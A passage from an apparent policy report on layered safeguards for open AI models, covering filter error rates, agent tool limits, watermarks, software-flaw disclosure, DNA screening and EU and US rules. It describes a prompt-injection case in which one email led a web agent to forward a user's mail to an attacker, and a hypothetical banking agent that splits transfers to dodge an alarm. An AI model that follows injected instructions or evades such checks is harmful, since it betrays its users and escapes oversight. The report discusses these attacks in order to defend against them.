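| WildGuard | 0.6% | 5.5% | 0.73 |
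| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.4% | 10.0% | 0.87 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.2% | 10.3% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.4% | 13.0% | 0.87 |
| PolyGuard | 0.6% | 15.0% | 0.87 |

Some of the real messages may have deserved a flag, and the researchers ran both versions of Qwen3Guard in strict mode. But in the example above, a filter that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless requests would raise about 105 false alarms for each harmful request it caught. WildGuard raised the fewest false alarms on real chats, though it was built for English and did worst across languages.

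Better training doesn't always remove this trade-off. Another filter, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), went through six rounds of extra training data. When it got better at recognising disguised harmful requests, it often blocked more harmless requests written in the same odd ways, and the reverse also happened.

Filters are also poor at recognising danger in requests that look like ordinary science. The five filters in the table scored between 0.88 and 0.95 on openly dangerous biology questions, but no higher than 0.21 on exam-style questions of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used. Each of those exam-style questions is fairly harmless alone, so a filter might reasonably let it through, but an attacker with some training could ask a long series of them.

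### Limiting tools and data

A content filter checks words and pictures, but many applications also let a model take actions, such as changing a booking. Ordinary software can limit those actions whatever the model writes. For example, if a clinic's assistant can read only the free appointment times and the logged-in patient's file, no prompt can make it reveal another patient's records. The assistant can also propose an appointment and leave a receptionist to confirm it.

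Agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps, need tighter limits because strangers may be able to give them orders. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. François and colleagues cite a test by Kapoor in which a single email made a web agent called Proxy summarise all of a user's emails and send them to an attacker. Filters catch only some of these attacks. In the *PGuard* tests, five filters scored between 0.42 and 0.62 at recognising prompt injections.

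Builders can also cap an agent's spending or make it ask before it sends a message or pays for something. OpenAI's agent Operator asked users to confirm such steps, and on banking sites it worked only while the user kept the page open. But every interruption makes an agent less useful, and people who get many approval requests may stop reading them.

Checking each action separately can miss harmful combinations. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that avoids the alarm on a $30,000 transfer by scheduling three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning. A cap on the day's total would prevent that. For combinations nobody has foreseen, they suggest a second model that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

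### Testing, logs and reports of harm

A builder should test the finished application, with its filter and tools in place, because published error rates may not apply to it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers in one set of tests and 56% in another that its developers had held back.

The clinic could start by testing the filter on 300 typical patient messages, in the languages its patients use. If the filter flags none of them, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the true rate of false alarms is below 1%. A few dozen messages would provide much weaker evidence. The clinic should also test forbidden requests, including disguised ones. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 filters, found them still vulnerable to harmful prompts rewritten in simple codes.

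Ponak warns that a filter can do well on a standard test because its built-in judgement happens to match the builder's rules, then fail where the two differ. The clinic's most useful test cases are therefore those where its rules are unusual. For example, a general filter may not flag advice to take a second painkiller.

After launch, logs help the clinic work out what went wrong. For each exchange, the clinic could record the versions of the model and filter, the filter's score and any tool the assistant used. These details are less sensitive than the full conversation, which the clinic could keep only when the filter flags it or a patient complains.

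Patients will notice some mistakes that the filter misses, so the assistant needs a button for reporting them. In other applications, the person harmed is often not a user. If someone uses an app to alter a woman's photograph, she may have no account with it, so the app's builder should accept reports from anyone. François and colleagues criticise AI safety work in general for focusing on a system's users and neglecting the other people it affects.

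### What the Columbia Convening found missing

Participants at the convening listed the available safety tools by type of harm and by stage of work, from preparing training data to monitoring a finished product. They found few monitoring tools and no open test of a model's safety for children. Of the 20 filters and filtering toolkits they compared, 13 worked only in English and just one accepted images. They also wanted a practical "cookbook", because builders had trouble choosing a filter and working out how to use it.

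Coverage of languages and images has improved since then. Calvi and colleagues tested Shieldstral on one set of texts in 17 languages and another in 28, and Ponak reports that the newest open filters usually accept images as well as text. The performance of image filters is still uneven. Shieldstral averaged 83.8% on three sets of image tests, but on the larger collection in *PGuard*, Meta's Llama Guard 4 averaged 47% and the best version of PGuard averaged 74%. Progress on agents looks slower, judging by the scores on prompt injection.

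Child safety was one of the most serious gaps. Tools available in 2024 mostly recognised known abuse images by their hashes, which doesn't work for new or AI-generated ones. At the end of 2025, ROOST still described open tools for child safety as among the most urgently needed. In November 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier for new images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags. That is far better than one in eleven, but it excludes the less certain flags and doesn't measure what the classifier missed.

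OpenAI also published details of how it evaluated the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed this because platforms had relied on only a few opaque tools. Two of them work for ROOST, which helps distribute the classifier, but they are right that a builder can't plan for errors without knowing the error rate. The classifier is not open. Builders use it through OpenAI's API, so a company that chose an open model to keep its users' images private would have to send those images to OpenAI for checking.

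Two guides now provide much of the practical instruction that builders need. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, explains how to write rules for a filter. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, October 2026) explains how to choose a filter by its cost, speed and accuracy on the builder's own rules.

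### Cost and skill

Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists high costs and a lack of expertise among the obstacles participants described. Hardware is now less of a problem. Shieldstral runs on a single consumer graphics card, and LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers, says the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Cheap filters matter because, as Ponak notes, companies often decide based on cost whether to check every request or only a sample. A company that checks one request in ten with a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests will catch fewer than one in ten of them.

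A builder also needs software for handling flags. ROOST began in February 2025 with more than $27 million from backers including OpenAI, Roblox and Discord (Bloomberg Government, *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online*, 2025). It offers two main programs, both free. Osprey looks for patterns of abuse across accounts and handles more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*. Coop sends flagged material to human reviewers, records their decisions, handles appeals and reports child abuse material to the American clearinghouse for such reports. The clinic could run Coop on its own machines to keep patients' messages in-house.

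ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that one adopter with tens of millions of users estimated a saving of about 95% on safety tools. ROOST does not name the company, and the estimate excludes reviewers' pay. A small builder still needs someone to write the rules, review flagged content and answer complaints. It can reduce that work by giving its product a narrow purpose and access to few tools.

Free tools help only the builders who install them, and Bouchaud and Semenzin's audit of Hugging Face apps suggests that few builders add any safeguard beyond what comes with the model. Developers and hosts could therefore help careless builders a good deal by supplying sample applications with a suitable filter already switched on.

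## What platforms and defenders outside AI can do

A person who runs a model at home avoids the filters of API providers and application builders, but he still has to do something with the output. To humiliate a classmate with a fake nude, he has to show it to other people. To break into a hospital's computers, he needs a flaw that the hospital hasn't fixed, and to make a virus, he needs biological material. Defenders can act at each of these steps without knowing which model he used, if any.

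### Removing intimate images

Model hosts can use ordinary hashes to recognise exact copies of a file. Social networks use perceptual hashes, which barely change when a picture changes slightly, because people crop, resize and re-save pictures. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grid and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. Meta's free program PDQ uses a more elaborate method that produces 256 ones and zeros. Platforms typically treat two pictures as copies if no more than about 30 of these digits differ.

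StopNCII lets adults make a hash of an intimate picture on their own phone and send only the hash to participating platforms, so they never have to show the picture to a stranger. But they need a copy of the picture, and the hash matches only that picture. Someone with an image generator can make another fake in a minute, and it will have a different hash. Most of the 24,105 images and videos that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan would not have matched any hash that platforms already had.

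App stores and advertising networks can act before anyone makes an image by refusing to carry or advertise apps that make fake nudes of people. These apps need stores and adverts to reach customers, much as the spam shops needed banks to take payments. Enforcement takes persistence. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind one such app, CrushAI, saying it had repeatedly evaded advert review on Facebook and Instagram. Store and advertising rules also don't affect someone who makes an image with a free model and sends it to a group chat.

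In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives victims a right to have nonconsensual intimate images removed. It covers both real and AI-generated images, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the consumer-protection agency that enforces this duty. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation, and people who post the images can face criminal charges. The law can cover messaging and gaming services as well as social media, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

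The FTC accepts complaints through a website and says it is investigating violations. Its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each removal request a number so that victims can track it. But the public still seems to lack figures on how many valid requests platforms receive, how many they meet within 48 hours, and how often the same image reappears. Without these figures, the public can't tell how well the law works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that cases of AI-generated intimate images and scams were well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remained limited.

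Platforms pay for the reviewers and matching software, but victims do much of the work because they have to find and report the images. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline is short for a large company, but a teenager's classmates could all see a picture within hours. Images in private groups may never reach anyone who would report them. The deadline also encourages platforms to remove material before checking whether the report is valid, and the Act, unlike American copyright law, has no procedure for the person who posted the material to object.

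### Watermarks and provenance records

Many harms from synthetic media depend on people believing that a fake is real. Watermarks and provenance records are meant to help people check what is real. These tools do less for victims of fake nudes, who may be humiliated even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

An invisible watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to its output and a detector can recognise. In a picture, it can be a set of tiny changes in brightness. In text, it can be a slight preference for certain words. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and a separate piece of software then picks one. With the help of a secret key, that software can divide the vocabulary in half before each pick and favour one half. A detector with the same key counts how many of the n words in a text came from the favoured half. If that count is g, the detector calculates

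z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

which measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. Suppose a 200-word text has 140 favoured words. Then z is about 5.7, and an ordinary text would score that high less than once in ten million times. In a 20-word message with 14 favoured words, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.8, and about one ordinary message in 17 would do as well. Short scam messages are therefore hard to identify this way.

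With a closed model, the company runs the software that picks the words, so customers can't turn off the text watermark. People who download an open model run that software themselves and can use a version that doesn't add the watermark. They can also skip the step that adds a watermark to a finished picture, just as they can turn off Stable Diffusion's safety filter. A developer can instead train the model so that its weights produce the watermark, but further training may weaken it, and if someone uploads a copy without the watermark, everyone else can use that copy.

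A provenance record is a signed history of a file. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program calculates a hash of the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. An editing program can add its own signed entry for each change. The record is separate from the picture, however, so a screenshot doesn't include it.

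Most genuine pictures have no provenance record, so a missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake. Records are more useful for proving that something is real. A newspaper can sign its photographs, and a bank could sign its messages so that email programs can flag unsigned ones. Camera makers, publishers and platforms would bear most of the cost, and the benefit grows slowly as more of them join. A woman who gets a call in her son's cloned voice has no record to check, but she can protect herself by hanging up and calling his usual number.

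### Finding software flaws before attackers do

Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the patch, attackers can no longer use that flaw, however good their AI model is. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders a head start on such repairs with Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

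The May update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often patch their own software quietly, so outsiders can't count the repairs.

Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, including wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but each device still needs the update.

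Anthropic publishes a running count for these projects. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The share of real flaws patched is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and some of those may be false alarms. Several thousand reports were still unresolved.

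A week later, the security company VulnCheck gave a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compared the 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". Both numbers make the project look worse than it is. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 as every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so many of these had never reached a maintainer. The 217 fixes come from a public ledger that reveals a flaw's details only after a waiting period, which probably explains most of the difference from 629.

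VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates of one another. In October it launched a service that sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had nine still to assess. The outside firms had judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers would never bother to fix. Volunteers who check false reports have less time to repair real flaws.

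VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. That may be right, but a project meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them would also lead to a low number if it worked. The figure also excludes any flaws that were exploited without anyone noticing.

### Why patching is slow

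In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. By November, 680 projects had received an average of about seven and a half reports each. A team that handled them one at a time, at two weeks each, would need about 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90 days researchers usually keep a flaw secret.

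Companies repairing their own code move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff and did not have to explain each flaw to a stranger and wait for a reply. Volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on, so they do much of the work of a defence that mostly benefits others. Anthropic pays for some of the checking and supports a programme that helps maintainers deal with reports, but someone still has to write and test each patch.

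On 8 September, shortly after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 open-source flaws as fixed. The ledger lags behind the repairs, but most of the work was clearly unfinished when people outside the programme gained a model with similar abilities. The head start seems to have helped browser makers and large companies much more than volunteer projects and the organisations that use their software.

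Restricting Mythos Preview also kept it from most defenders. Saxe complained that attackers were gaining powerful open models just as defenders were being denied the best closed one. Anthropic had already begun a programme that lets verified security professionals use its public models with some safeguards off, but those models were worse than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

A hospital whose old equipment gets no patches can still require a second proof of identity at login, separate that equipment from the rest of its network, and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These measures are not new, and they take money and staff time. But they limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, which patching cannot do.

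### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want, and they receive the molecules by post. Some viruses can be rebuilt from such pieces, so a person who wants to make one may need a supplier even if an AI model has explained everything else.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen each order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking that the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible reason to want it. A group of suppliers agreed to do this voluntarily in 2009. In June 2026, GEN published an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The signatories included heads of major AI companies and some of the industry's critics. They also wanted suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators could trace a dangerous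 sequence that screening had missed.

Screening DNA synthesis orders also protects against people who never use AI. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, estimates that about 100,000 people could already engineer a pandemic virus. That number is hard to verify, but even a much smaller one would be a good reason to screen orders, whatever happens to open models.

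American policy has changed direction several times. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding, before a new executive order in 2025 overrode that arrangement. The White House finally published a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, written for a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the new rules:

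- Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
- New machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory must refuse jobs that an approved screening program has not authorised.
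- NIST will set the standards and test suppliers with mock orders.
- Violators can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

Most American screening was still voluntary in late 2026 because the rules take full effect only in October 2027. Even then, they will not cover private companies or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. DNA can cost as little as seven cents a letter, according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), so a supplier that pays for screening may have trouble competing with one that doesn't. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for the industry. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier.

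*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that experts interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy but found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders too short to need screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that laboratories already own many DNA-making machines without the new controls, and that the government only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She added that people can alter organisms without ordering DNA. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time and is not guaranteed enough money.

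Screening programs can also fail to recognise a dangerous sequence. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that some programs missed versions of known toxins that AI tools had redesigned. The team told the programs' makers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The updates took months to make. They reached the main suppliers quickly because only a few companies make such software, but they had no effect at suppliers that don't screen.

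In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would still succeed 28% of the time. A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would nearly always succeed, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information obscure. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand.

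### The speed of attack and defence

People who favour open models often argue that society can adapt to new abilities once defenders have them too. The time available for adapting varies a great deal between harms:

| Harm | Time an attacker needs | Time defenders need |
|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate images | Minutes with a ready-made tool | Up to 48 hours after a valid request |
| Software flaws | Eight hours of computing in one of Anthropic's tests, starting from a known flaw | Two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, plus the time users take to install the patch |
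| Engineered viruses | Unknown | Years for a vaccine campaign, in Amodei's view |

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei called defence against engineered viruses "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Drug companies won authorisation for vaccines within a year of the virus being identified, which was extraordinarily fast. But vaccines can't be sent out overnight like a browser update, and making enough doses and giving them to billions of people took much longer.

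Amodei's comparison is strongest for defences that can start only after an attack, such as vaccines, which have to match the virus. DNA screening could stop an attack before it begins. The technology already exists, and the delay has been mostly political. Suppliers began screening voluntarily in 2009, and in 2027 the United States will have enforceable rules for only some customers. The White House missed its own deadline by more than twice the time open models usually take to match the hacking skills of the best closed ones.

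If biology follows the same pattern, a government that waits until a closed model shows a dangerous ability will probably not have new defences ready before an open model catches up. It would have to pay for them earlier, based on a forecast. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness as well as screening. Those would also help in a natural pandemic, so a government could justify them even if it doubted that AI would ever help anyone make a virus.

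## Dividing responsibility among the layers

Many of these safeguards are voluntary, and each company in the stack can hope that another will pay for them. A developer may leave filtering to application builders, while a builder assumes that the model is already safe. Srikumar and colleagues cite two studies of AI supply chains which suggest that this can result in no company taking responsibility.

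### The workshop's fifteen measures

Participants at the 2024 workshop held by Partnership on AI and GitHub reached an initial consensus on 15 measures. They named the actors with the main responsibility for each measure, and for seven they also named a supporting role they thought worth exploring. An adapter is anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes the model.

| Stage | Measure | Main responsibility | Supporting role |
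|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Filter training data | Developer | Adapter |
| Prevent | Test for safety and misuse | Developer | Adapter, builder |
| Prevent | Mark AI-generated content | Developer, builder | |
| Prevent | Give builders guidance and tools | Developer | Adapter, host |
| Prevent | Publish a licence that bans harmful uses | Developer | |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Host | |
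| Prevent | Add safeguards for a particular use | Adapter, builder | |
| Prevent | Stage the release | Developer | |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Developer | Adapter |
| Prevent | Sign or "fingerprint" the model | Developer | |
| Detect | Monitor misuse and user feedback | Developer, builder | Adapter, host |
| Detect | Open channels for incident reports | Developer, host, builder | Adapter |
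| Respond | Penalise people who break the rules | Host, builder | |
| Respond | Plan for incidents and withdrawal | Developer, host | Adapter |
| Respond | Publish transparency reports | Developer, host, builder | |

Responsibility is clearest for moderating hosted models, because only the host can take down a listing on its own site. The model developer, the app company and the host all need to accept incident reports, because a victim may not know whether the model, the app or the site is at fault. It is unsettled who should test a model for safety after fine-tuning, since the original developer has the main responsibility for testing but never sees the fine-tuned version.

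The developer has a main role in 12 of the 15 measures and the adapter in only one, even though the developer can no longer monitor its model after release and many safeguards disappear during fine-tuning, which is the adapter's work. Srikumar and colleagues thought adapters might need closer attention from policymakers as that part of the industry matured.

With a closed model, one company often fills several of these roles. That makes it easier to say who is responsible, but it also centralises control.

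### Four questions for assigning a duty

Assigning a duty to someone who cannot carry it out does little good. It helps to ask who can see the problem, who can act on it, how burdensome acting would be, and who gains from ignoring it.

The developer cannot see that the clinic's fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, but the clinic can find out with an afternoon of testing. The clinic has little to gain from skipping the tests, so clear instructions from the developer may be enough to get it to run them. But a firm that fine-tunes assistants for hundreds of clinics saves money by skipping the tests, while patients bear the harm, so a contract or a law probably needs to require them.

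Instructions are not enough for the photo editors on Hugging Face that undress people. An editor's developer and Hugging Face can both find the problem by testing the tool, as AI Forensics did. But the developer wants users and Hugging Face benefits from traffic, so someone who gains from neither, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, should check their work.

When a fraudster runs a model on his own computer, only he can see how he uses it, and he profits from the fraud. The useful duties in this case are therefore those assigned to the email service and the bank.

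### What the EU requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory. It applies to developers who put general-purpose models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (scope article, Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so Moonshot and Z.ai can have the same duties as Mistral. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly that much computing.

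The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the main provision, gives these developers four duties:

- Keep technical documentation on training, testing and results, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training data.

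Developers of open models are exempt from the first two if they do not charge for the model, the licence lets anyone use, change and pass it on, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains.

The exemption spares small projects much paperwork, but it removes a duty that matters for layered safeguards. Builders who download a model may have no sales contact or support desk to ask about its faults, so they need good documentation more than a closed company's customers do. The developer must still publish some information on usage, but it could be much less detailed than the second duty requires.

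The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this above 10^25 training operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, so large open models have exceeded the threshold since 2024. A developer who expects a model to exceed it must tell the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests.

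Developers of systemic-risk models must test them against hostile use, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Some of these duties suit open models better than others. Hostile testing is as feasible for an open model as for a closed one, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. Protection from theft has little purpose once anyone can download the weights, and reducing a risk that appears after release falls mostly to people other than the developer.

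*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But companies still lack settled technical standards. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated this October) notes that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models and points developers to a voluntary code of practice.

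### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible for it

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Even then, they have to document only the changes and the new training data.

Many developers do not publish how much computing they used. For these cases, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a substitute figure of a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

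The rule protects clinics and hobbyists from obligations meant for companies like Meta, but it also exempts almost everyone who removes safeguards. The fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took about 0.05% of the computing used in the original training, roughly 1/600 of the threshold, and removing a model's refusals can take far less.

The threshold is only indicative. According to BCLP, the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing every refusal from a leading model has such an effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

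A builder can also become responsible for a model without changing it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes a developer that supplies a model outside the EU to a company that sells a product containing it inside the EU. The developer normally remains responsible, but if the developer has clearly ruled out such use, the company selling the product takes over its duties. A small builder should therefore read the licence before choosing a model.

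### What the EU requires of builders

Most of the act's requirements for builders apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or sorts emergency patients by urgency. An assistant that only answers questions about appointments would probably not count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July and postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late.

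| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General duties for models | Developer | In force; models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | Developer | In force on the same terms |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Builder | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content so that software can detect it | Builder | In force; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
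| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent | Builder and professional user | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk systems | Builder, with help from suppliers | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

When the high-risk rules apply, the builder and the supplier of its model will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. Suppliers of most free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how a builder who downloaded a model from a public site and has never spoken to its developer will reach such an agreement.

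The ban on intimate images divides responsibility more carefully. It covers systems made to produce such images, as well as any other system that predictably produces them without "significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The user breaks the rule only by using the system to make such images. Builders must also correct misuse that they observe or hear about, but under the amending regulation, what is reasonable depends on how they distributed the system, for example as an open-source release. Someone who runs a photo editor on a website can watch for abuse and block it, so authorities can expect more of them than of someone who published the code.

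This is close to the test of who can see and act, but it leaves gaps. The ban applies to AI systems, and it is unclear how far that term covers a file of weights alone or a LoRA add-on trained on one woman's photographs. The act's definition of a professional user also excludes personal activity, so the case of a teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate falls to criminal law.

### American rules

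The United States has no comparable federal law. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images but places no duties on the developers of image generators. Congress has been considering broader rules, including a bipartisan House proposal from June (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither has become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to outlast November's elections, though the elections could lead to a federal standard.

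For developers of open models, the most important rules are California's. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and has no exception for open models. These developers must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law mainly requires disclosure and does not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

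Starting in January 2027, another California law will apply to sites that offer model weights for download. The AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, will forbid them from knowingly offering image, video or audio generators that don't put the required disclosures in their output. Complying could be difficult for a site with millions of uploads, although the word "knowingly" suggests that the site need not inspect them all.

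### Should developers pay for later misuse?

Liability would make developers bear the cost of harm they could have prevented. Suppose a developer could prevent $5 million of harm to strangers by spending $1 million to filter its training data. If nobody can make it pay for the harm, it saves $1 million by not filtering, while the victims bear the $5 million loss. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would filter, and its insurer might also require it to.

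Open developers object that they cannot control copies on other people's computers. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have kept the original developer responsible for many altered versions of its largest models unless the person altering them had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Removing refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so the person who did it would not have become responsible as a developer. The EU's one-third rule doesn't make that person responsible as a developer either.

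Unlimited liability would also affect developers unevenly. A university might stop publishing models, while a rich company could carry on and a foreign one might ignore a court's judgment. No developer could pay for the gravest harms. The damage from an engineered pandemic, for example, would exceed the value of any company, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to prevent such harms.

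Suing the developer is also difficult because the victim would have to prove which model the attacker used and that a safer release would have stopped him. There may be no record if the attacker ran the model on his own computer, and the developer can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. Lawsuits are more promising against hosts, API providers and application builders, who keep records and can be warned about a problem in time to act.

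Limiting the duty to what a developer can do before release would ease much of the disagreement. An open developer cannot promise that nobody will misuse its model, but it can filter the data, test the most dangerous modified version it can make, warn builders about known faults and respond to reports. A court could ask whether a competent developer would have done these things given the foreseeable harm. That would leave some victims without compensation, for example when a developer took every reasonable step and an attacker still succeeded. Governments could compensate them from a fund that developers pay into, though this would do less to reward careful developers.

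New EU product liability rules, which apply to products put on sale from 9 December 2026, shift much of the cost to builders. They treat software as a product but exempt free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that puts such software in its own product can still be liable if a defect injures someone, which would give the clinic's supplier a good reason to test the model it chose. But the rules are about defective products, so a bank's customers could hardly use them against the developer whose model wrote a convincing letter.

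### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer can publish its model under a licence that prohibits fraud, harassment or weapons work. The licence can influence companies with lawyers, and it gives hosts a reason to remove models that violate its terms. It has little effect on fraudsters, because they are already breaking criminal law.

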